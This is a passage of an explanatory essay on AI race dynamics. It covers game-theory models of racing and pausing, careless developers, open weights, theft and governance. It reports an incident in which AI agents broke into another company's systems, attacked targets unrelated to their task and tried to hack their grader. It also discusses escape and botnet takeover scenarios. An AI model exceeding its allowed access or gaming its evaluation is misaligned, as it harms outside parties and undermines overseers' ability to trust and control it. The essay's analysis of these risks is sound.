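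A race between developers may be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. An agreement to stop needs enforcement because each side would gain by breaking it. In a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, each side prefers to stop if the other stops. Each side has no reason to cheat once it is confident that the other will stop, but it does need that confidence.

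*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that beliefs about disaster determine which game the two sides are playing. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −9, and nothing happens if neither side builds. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows one side's average payoff for two probabilities that the winner loses control of its AI.

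| This side | The other side | 5% chance of disaster (prisoner's dilemma) | 20% chance of disaster (stag hunt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Pauses | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Pauses | Builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |
| Builds | Builds | −0.45 | −1.80 |

In both columns, a side that expects the other to build should build too. The columns differ in the first two rows. If the other side pauses, a side that builds can expect to gain when the chance of disaster is 5 per cent and to lose when it is 20 per cent. The expected gain becomes a loss once the chance of disaster passes *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the size of the loss from disaster. That threshold is 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

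This formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose, because a side can't lose to a rival that has stopped. But the worse losing would be, the surer a side must be that its rival will pause too. At a 20 per cent chance of disaster, a side should pause if it thinks the other is at least 44 per cent likely to do the same. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, it needs to be 71 per cent sure. At an 11 per cent chance of disaster, just past the point where the game becomes a stag hunt, it needs to be 90 per cent sure even with the original payoffs. So two sides in a stag hunt can still have good reason to race.

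*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes two people who think restraint is hopeless. Hunter Ash points out that a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack but not against a rival that already has a working superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%". Leopold Aschenbrenner expects any agreement to be unstable because a country could break out of it too easily. Ash's threshold is right for someone who thinks disaster is only as bad as winning is good. That is an odd view for a government, but one of the post's readers pointed out that an individual might see winning as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever.

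Some leaders of AI companies talk as if they were in a stag hunt, where each player would rather stop if the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would rather carry on while the others stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was asked in January whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that he would prefer that. These public statements are weak evidence of what either man would do, because no such pause was on offer and neither had to commit to one.

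Researchers have reached similar conclusions about countries. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma". They argue that countries want to win because they believe superintelligence would give them a decisive military advantage, and that this belief also makes the race dangerous, partly because a country might go to war to stop a rival from gaining that advantage.

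*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. Let *A* be the payoff from finishing first and *B* the payoff from finishing second. Let *x* be the chance that a cautious country beats an accelerating one, and *c* the loss to each country if either accelerates. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma exactly when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the left side is 16, so if *c* is above 16, neither country gains by accelerating while the other is cautious. In a version where the countries choose again in every round, Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier when the final breakthrough is unlikely to come soon, because the countries have more time to benefit from working together.

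### Would countries stop out of self-interest?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents the most optimistic of these models and argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve each country's own interests. In the model, two countries choose whether to race or pause, and a country that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The main variable, *C*, is the harm from a disaster relative to the value of a safe victory.

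For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, the paper's formulas give two thresholds for *C*. Both countries race if *C* is below about 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if it is above about 8.9. Between those values, they are in a stag hunt. Doubling the uncertainty about who would win lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a country gains less by racing if luck is likely to decide the result.

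If one country has a clear lead of 0.2 on the model's scale and *C* is 2.5, it pauses regardless of what the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk a disaster. The laggard races, because that is its only realistic chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". It is the opposite of the result in which the leader of a close race drops its precautions to stay in front.

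The model makes a moratorium look easier than it is, because its "pause" is closer to careful development than to a ban. If both countries pause, they still finish the race, with complete safety, and one of them still wins. In the LessWrong model, a mutual pause means that nobody builds anything. At the same 15 per cent risk, that pause is stable only if disaster is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good.

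Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people now see the danger as greater. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes. These show that concern has grown, but not that any government would give up a lead because of it. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

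### When two firms would rather slow down

In most of the models so far, each side chooses only once, but real developers can speed up, slow down and react to one another. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or holding capability growth to a speed that safety work can match. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two firms that care only about profit would do this without a government making them.

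Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Meanwhile a safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of institutions' preparations, advances at a constant speed *g*, somewhere between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can end both firms' profits forever, and the risk rises (or at least never falls) as the gap grows. The condition for pacing uses three more symbols:

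- α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits.
- β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. It is smaller than α, so both firms profit if they advance together.
- λ_eff, the effective hazard, is the rate at which disaster strikes if both firms race. Because the true rate changes as the gap widens, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

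If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. If both keep to the threshold, profits grow at *g*(α − β). So racing adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to their growth, and in exchange they accept the hazard. Two firms that are level with each other and with the threshold do at least as well by pacing as by racing if

λ_eff ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Fudenberg and Koh use an example with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the right side is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. They assume firms discount future profits at a rate *r* of 3. As a multiple of current profit, the value of pacing is 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.4. The value of racing is 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ_eff), which falls as the hazard rises.

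| Effective hazard | Value of both racing | Value of both pacing | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Either racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Only pacing |

The boundary between the last two rows is at (1 − *g*)α, which is 1 here. It is higher than the first boundary because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. Either way it gives up some of its own progress, but if its rival slows too, it also suffers less from the rival's progress. Between the boundaries, the firms are again in a stag hunt, where both would be better off pacing but each will race if it expects the other to race.

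Firms can keep racing to avoid even a tiny loss. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 times its current profit if it tries slowing down while its rival keeps going, and 0.3448 times if it races from the start.

Pacing is easier to sustain when safety work is faster, the hazard is higher or firms care more about the future. However, the opportunity for voluntary restraint can pass, because if AI is already far enough above the threshold, even two cooperative firms would rather race than wait for safety to catch up. They would give up growth while they waited, and the systems they had already built would remain dangerous.

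These firms would accept an alarming level of risk. Suppose that racing makes both firms' profits grow at 20 per cent a year and pacing halves that rate. The condition then requires a hazard of at least 0.1, which is about a 9.5 per cent chance of disaster every year. At 9 per cent they would rather race, because in this model a disaster costs them only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about other people's losses would slow down sooner.

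### What a rival can't see

When a company deploys AI internally, its rivals see only part of its progress. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by letting each firm see the other's capability only after a fixed delay. A firm that has promised to pace itself can then race in secret, and by the time its rival finds out and responds, the firm has a lead it can keep.

If the hazard is too low for pacing even without a delay, the delay makes no difference. If the hazard is above the higher boundary, pacing lasts however long the delay is. In between, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.61 units of time, or about seven months if the unit is a year. At a hazard of 0.6, the maximum is about one month. So when firms only slightly prefer pacing, even a short period of secrecy is enough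 to end it. The model also implies that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress early, if they had a reliable way to do it.

Their July paper, *Racing to Ruin*, deals with a different kind of uncertainty. In its model, a firm that stops can't start again, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, but competition can still push the hazard much higher before then. In one example, two firms that always split the market evenly stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. If a firm's share depends on how far ahead it is, they may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8.

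If news of a stop travels slowly enough, a firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues, so both firms may race until disaster is certain. Suppose also that each firm suspects its rival is reckless and will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible.

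Faster detection doesn't always help. It reduces what a firm loses by stopping first, but it also gives the firm more reason to wait until it is sure the other has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in transparency can therefore prevent an early stop that would otherwise have worked, while a larger improvement makes it possible again. In this case, a partly effective monitoring scheme could be worse than none, but only if both firms were already willing to stop on trust.

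### How well do the assumptions hold?

Most of these models have two players, but there are at least three leading American developers, and Axios notes that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap. A pause gets harder to trust as the number of developers grows. If each rival is 90 per cent likely to keep a promise, five independent rivals will all keep it only 59 per cent of the time. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) adds a point economists have long known, that in a large group each member's restraint does less good while the temptation to abandon it stays the same.

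In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in a model that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the industry's spending from safety to speed. They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. Racing can still be rational, because a firm that drops out doesn't escape the danger if its rivals carry on.

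The models also assume that a disaster hurts everyone equally. Extinction would, but the damage was limited in most of the loss-of-control scenarios for which Stix and colleagues estimated costs. A company whose AI shut down hospitals would bear only part of the harm, so it would have less reason to prevent the accident than the models suggest. But the company, unlike its rivals, would also face lawsuits and lose customers, which would give it more reason to be careful.

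Models of the race usually assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, which is also doubtful, since a losing developer's system could escape too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the overall risk, and nobody knew how capable the developers were, both sides took less care because each carried part of the burden of safety while the other shared the benefit. By contrast, the LessWrong poster noted in a comment that if a loser's AI is dangerous enough, both sides may prefer to pause regardless of what the other does. The results differ because in the first model someone will build the technology either way, while in the second a side can reduce the number of dangerous systems by not building one.

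The most doubtful assumption is that everyone knows the risk and agrees about it. Nobody can observe a safety threshold or measure a hazard rate for superintelligence. Suppose one side puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent and the other at 20 per cent. In the payoff table above, the first side builds whatever the other does. If the second side knows this, it does better by building too (−1.80) than by not building (−2.60), even though it is frightened and would have kept an agreement. The more optimistic side can therefore lead both to build.

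But beliefs can change quickly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". According to Axios, he said it had forced the company to pause its model training, and he later said that developers might have to pace AI. A serious public incident might do more than years of argument about probabilities to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

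Finally, some people in AI companies care about humanity's future and not only about profit, which should make them more cautious. But good intentions can also speed up a race, because a developer that believes its rivals are careless has almost as much reason to hurry as one that hates them. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a low enmity of 0.2 values a completely safe rival's victory at 0.8. If it thinks the rival has a 75 per cent chance of causing a disaster, it values that victory at only 0.2, which is how much a team with an enmity of 0.8 would value a safe rival's victory.

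## Why might the least careful developer pose the greatest danger?

Some people argue that careless developers are the main danger, mainly because one developer's failure may be enough to cause a disaster, however careful the others are. They add that the more developers there are, the more likely it is that one will misjudge a risk. They also argue that skipping safety work makes a developer faster, and that careless developers catch up when careful ones slow down. If all of this is true, the first AI system to escape human control will probably come from the developer that did the least to prevent it.

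### One failure may be enough

Suppose five developers each build a system that could escape control. Four are careful and each have a 2 per cent chance of losing control, while the fifth is careless and has a 30 per cent chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five keep control is 0.98⁴ × 0.70, or about 65 per cent. That leaves a 35 per cent chance that at least one fails.

| What changes | Chance that at least one developer loses control |
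|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% |
| The four careful developers halve their risk | 33% |
| The four careful developers eliminate their risk | 30% |
| The careless developer halves its risk | 22% |
| The careless developer drops out | 8% |

The careless developer is as dangerous as about 18 careful ones combined. With these invented numbers, a government that could influence only one developer should choose the careless one. A company whose safeguards are already excellent does almost nothing for the world's safety by improving them, unless others copy it.

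The sum only counts failures that harm everyone, and no failure so far has come close to that. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, no worse aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one man's forecast, but such a botnet would also harm the customers of careful companies.

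### How five sensible developers can make one bad decision

A group can do something dangerous even if none of its members is careless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies cases where any one member can act for the whole group. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner who thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

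Suppose five developers are each deciding whether to let their AI train its successor without human review, and doing so is in fact dangerous. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. For *N* developers who each have a chance *p* of making this mistake, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from the size of people's errors. Each agent's estimate of a step's value is the true value plus a random error, and the agent acts if the estimate is above zero. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a single agent acts wrongly 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is about 50 per cent. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action, but the most optimistic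 estimate decides whether the step is taken. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much.

One of their examples resembles the AI race. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

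The figure of 41 per cent rests on the assumption that the developers' errors are independent. But AI companies read the same research and hire from the same pool of people, so they may well make the same mistake. If all five always reached the same verdict, the chance would be only 10 per cent. The true chance is probably between the two figures.

If the developers' errors are independent, requiring a majority of the five to approve before any of them acts would cut the chance of a wrong decision from 41 per cent to 0.9 per cent. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. Agents who can't communicate can protect themselves by asking what they would believe if they were the only one in favour. In one version of the model, an agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two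 agents, and above 1 when there are four.

A vote among frontier developers would underrepresent researchers who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build, because they tend not to run companies that are building it. Bostrom and colleagues make the general point that some people lack the ability to act only because they decided long ago that acting was a bad idea.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own advice, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored everyone else. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to his colleagues. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues for that side. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. A stronger reply is that people can recover from most bad acts of independence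 but might not recover from one involving self-improving AI.

The curse only partly supports the idea that the least careful developer poses the greatest danger. It explains why adding developers adds risk, but all five developers in the example are equally careful, and nobody could tell in advance which of them would make the mistake.

### Does carelessness win races?

Competition tempts every developer to cut safety work, as in the models of the race. But a race could favour careless developers even if nobody cut safety work in response to competition. Suppose a careful developer spends ten months on each generation of AI, including two on safety, and a careless one skips those two months. After 40 months the careful developer has finished four generations and the careless one five. If each generation also speeds up work on the next, the gap will widen. The eventual leader may be ahead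 partly because it did less safety work.

This applies only to safety work that doesn't help the developer. A model that cheats on its tests or deletes a customer's files is a bad product, so the developer would have reason to spend some of those two months anyway. Competition leads developers to drop the rest, such as precautions against rare failures that would mostly hurt other people.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also reward care. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few people have done so. He calls this a "Race to the Top" but admits a tension, because it works best for the company in the lead, and being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The evidence is his own account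 of his company. Recruits and customers also can't reward precautions they can't see, and much of the work on self-improving AI isn't visible to them.

### When careful developers slow down

Anthropic has made the catch-up argument most explicitly. In its June paper on self-improvement, it wrote that slowing AI down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let "the least cautious actors catch up". One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mostly change who was leading.

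This reasoning has already changed Anthropic's own rules. Its earlier safety framework committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic still promises to hold back a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A separate promise covers the case where all its competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it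 has not committed to pausing in a close race with careless rivals.

The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, thinks it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. It adds that whether the change does good depends on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies react. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, is less charitable and describes Anthropic as committed to racing to superintelligence. Both views could be right, because a company that honestly says it will stop only if its rivals do is still planning to keep going if they don't.

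The argument that the lead would pass to the least careful developer if the leader slowed down also assumes that this developer is close behind. If Anthropic paused, the lead would probably pass to another large American developer, which might be no more careless than Anthropic.

Followers may also depend on the leader's progress. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one, which takes much less compute than starting from scratch. Amodei wrote in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weight models that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or beyond. If he is right, followers who rely on distillation would slow down soon after the leader did. They would close the gap during a pause, but then have to do their own research to go further. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race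 With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a related point, describing China's strategy as a "fast follow".

In November Anthropic slowed down a little. It will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. These steps are too small to be much of a test of restraint. If the nearest careless rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up less than half of the lead, and the 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Still, Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in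 early trading on the news, so investors did not punish this much restraint.

### Laggards, secret projects and authoritarian governments

People who worry about careless developers have different developers in mind. One is a company that has fallen behind and cuts back on safety to catch up. But leading companies also face commercial pressure to hurry. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, points out that the prospect of going public at a valuation of over a trillion dollars gave Anthropic and OpenAI a strong incentive to keep up the pace. Commercial pressure alone therefore doesn't make laggards more dangerous than leaders. To pose a greater danger, a laggard would have to be more desperate or less closely watched.

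In the July statement, Amodei named authoritarian states as his primary concern, with China the most capable of them. He fears that one will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to impose extreme repression. He wrote that the most dangerous model might be one "trained in secret" and given only to China's army and security ministry. Anthropic had argued in a May 2026 paper that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

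The argument for staying ahead of China is mostly about how its government would use AI, for example to watch its citizens. A state that uses AI this way still controls it. So the argument may be a good reason to stay ahead, but it doesn't show that China is more likely than an American company to let a system escape.

Secrecy is a better reason to expect loss of control. A secret project has no independent evaluators or customers to report faults, and its staff may be afraid to pass on bad news. Anthropic warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, so a secret project could continue through an international pause. But a secret project in a democracy would have many of the same weaknesses. A regime that depends on control also has an obvious motive not to build an AI it can't direct. Amodei thinks China might join in testing for AI-made biological weapons because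 that would be in its interest, and it might join in testing for loss of control for the same reason.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* rejects the focus on China, arguing that being authoritarian is an internal characteristic of a country and doesn't make that country a threat to others. That is a fair reply to the fear of conquest, but it doesn't address the danger of an accident. A system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would threaten other countries even if the government meant them no harm.

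### The dispute over open-weight models

Open-weight models would give a capable system to people who have never built one. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the dispute over them intensified in July 2026 after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using such models from China. Microsoft then organised an open letter defending open-weight models, which Anthropic didn't sign. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI.

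Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He also said that capable open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones, because it is very difficult to apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them after release. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can take it offline. If 1,000 groups each modify an open model, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of making a disastrous change, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will make such a change.

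Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it denies that closed models are safe by default, because attackers can breach them, they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It argues that open models let many more researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards, and give defenders tools comparable to those of attackers.

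Amodei accepts much of this, but thinks it at least as likely that wide access will help attackers more than defenders. In biology, for example, he thinks a capable model might quickly help somebody turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. He would rather require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, than decide in advance which kind is more dangerous.

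Both sides have money at stake. Many of the signatories sell the chips, cloud services or software that people use to run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Neither side says much about loss of control. Amodei mentions "serious alignment problems" in passing, and the letter lists "self-improving models" as a benefit to business without discussing the risk. That risk depends heavily on compute. Somebody who downloads a model can run it, but training a better successor takes far more chips than most people have. Open weights are therefore more likely to lead to an escape by an existing system than to a secret intelligence explosion. Tests before release would help reduce the risk of an escape, but they can't cover changes users make to the model afterwards.

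### Stealing a model

A thief can get a frontier model without building one or waiting for a release. Anthropic's policy treats theft as a danger at several levels of capability. It recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, developers have enough security to make theft unlikely even by well-resourced attackers, roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. It also recommends protection against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own.

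Even a careful company can add to the danger if its model is stolen. The thief gets the model's abilities without the staff, monitoring or rules that kept it in check. A leading company with weak security therefore risks supplying the least careful actor, and the further ahead the company is, the more capable the stolen model would be.

### Shared flaws, unequal access and defence

The calculation at the start treats the five failures as independent, but Amodei doubts that they are. He thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Developers that use similar methods may share the same flaws.

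Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that no current method can control a system capable of escaping, in which case all five developers fail. Otherwise the original figures apply. The total risk is then 48 per cent, and removing the careless developer leaves 26 per cent. That is still a big improvement, but it cuts the risk by less than half, compared with more than three quarters in the original calculation. Other kinds of overlap would strengthen the argument. If the careful developers always failed together, and only when the careless one also failed, the total risk would be 30 per cent and removing the careless one would leave 2 per cent.

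The calculation also assumes that all five developers can build a dangerous system. If the careless one had a one-in-ten chance of doing so, the risk it poses would fall from 30 per cent to 3 per cent, and the total risk to about 11 per cent. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites an estimate that Huawei would have 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Yet Chinese developers remain close to the frontier, which Anthropic attributes partly to smuggled chips and the use of American compute in foreign data centres. Chip production alone is therefore a poor guide to who could build a dangerous system.

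Finally, the calculation assumes that nobody stops a system once it escapes. Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that somebody else built carelessly. If defenders stopped half of all escapes before they did serious harm, whichever developer built the system, the total would fall from 35 to 18 per cent. But the defenders would need systems at least roughly as capable as the one that escaped, which gives careful developers another reason to stay ahead. Defence is also harder when an attack takes days and the remedy takes years, as Amodei fears with biological weapons.

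A small failure can also protect everyone by frightening developers into taking more care, as the Hugging Face break-in did at OpenAI, but only if it happens before a large one.

### What experts expect from competition

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds, each judging the risks in their own field. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states race to develop AI and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

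Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts on average put the chance that competition would lead to catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) if companies and governments carried on as usual, and at about 7 per cent if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. This was one of the largest falls for any risk, so the experts may think that racing is easier to fix than most other dangers. But Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk rated high to begin with has more room to fall, and that the experts may have had different precautions in mind.

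A catastrophe in this study could be a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, so the figures are weak evidence about extinction or permanent loss of control. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. The experts also weren't asked whether careless developers are more dangerous than leading ones. They held the developers of general-purpose models and governments mainly responsible for most risks. Saeri and colleagues doubt that voluntary action by developers will be enough, because a company that slows down for safety bears the cost itself while everyone shares the benefit. This problem applies equally to the most and least careful developers.

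## How can a poorly governed developer be recognised?

A poorly governed developer lacks working safety rules, outside scrutiny, security, or people with the power to stop a project. Outsiders can check for some of these much more easily than others. For example, anyone can read a company's safety framework, but very few people can find out whether its head of safety has ever successfully opposed a decision.

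| What to check | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI-driven research | A measurable level, with a stated consequence | No threshold, or one that triggers nothing |
| Power to halt a project | Somebody can stop work against the chief executive's wishes | The chief executive always has the last word |
| Security against theft | Outsiders test it, and no insider has unlimited access | The company offers only assurances |
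| Internal deployment | Risk review before staff use a new model, and logs of what its agents do | Review only before public release |
| Incident reporting | The company publishes its own failures promptly | Victims or journalists reveal them |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can report anonymously to somebody outside management | The company enforces gagging clauses |
| Outside evaluators | They see internal data and publish without permission | They see only the finished model, or the company can veto their report |

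No developer passes all seven tests, so poor governance is a matter of degree.

### How much self-improvement is too much?

Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic also counts a doubling that it expects but has not yet seen.

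"Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would therefore produce an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9), not an 18-fold gain.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) each set two levels.

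| Developer | Threshold | What the developer says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all research staff, or progress doubles | Log and analyse all important development work, research much stronger security, test alignment, and publish a risk report with outside review |
| OpenAI, "High" | Every researcher gains the equivalent of a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Strengthen security |
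| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI researcher, or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Strengthen security and review the safety case for large internal deployments |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same, with still stronger security |

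A company that improves its models twice as fast as before has crossed Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's lower one. It would not reach OpenAI's upper threshold until the speed-up was fivefold, unless it built a superhuman researcher first. OpenAI's upper threshold has the strictest consequence of the three, but it is also the last to be triggered. Google DeepMind's threshold uses the word "substantially" without giving a number, so outsiders can't tell when the company has crossed it. Anthropic's threshold is the easiest to test, but crossing it does not oblige the company to stop anything. Under a separate promise, Anthropic would delay a model, but only while it had a significant lead over its rivals.

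Other developers have published less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that xAI has a framework but no procedure linking breaches of its thresholds to deployment decisions, and that it publishes no data on its models' ability to do AI research. Meta's framework covers loss of control, but the institute's reviewers found its thresholds, like those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, insufficiently measurable. The three Chinese companies in the Index, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, have no published framework, and the reviewers also want the French company Mistral to publish a full one.

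### Who can say no?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission. The board and the trust have to approve the decision only when it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would pose much of the danger anyway. This extra check is sensible, since every developer can use that excuse. In other cases, the people who answer for the company's commercial success also make the final decision about its risks.

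The Future of Life Institute's reviewers find similar weaknesses at other developers. They want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and they can't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives.

When nobody can overrule the chief executive, staff who speak up are one of the few remaining checks. Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously and to someone other than the officer in charge of it. The board receives quarterly updates. The company also promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, according to the Index, but the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The reviewers found no published whistleblower policy at the three Chinese companies.

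### Models that only the company can see

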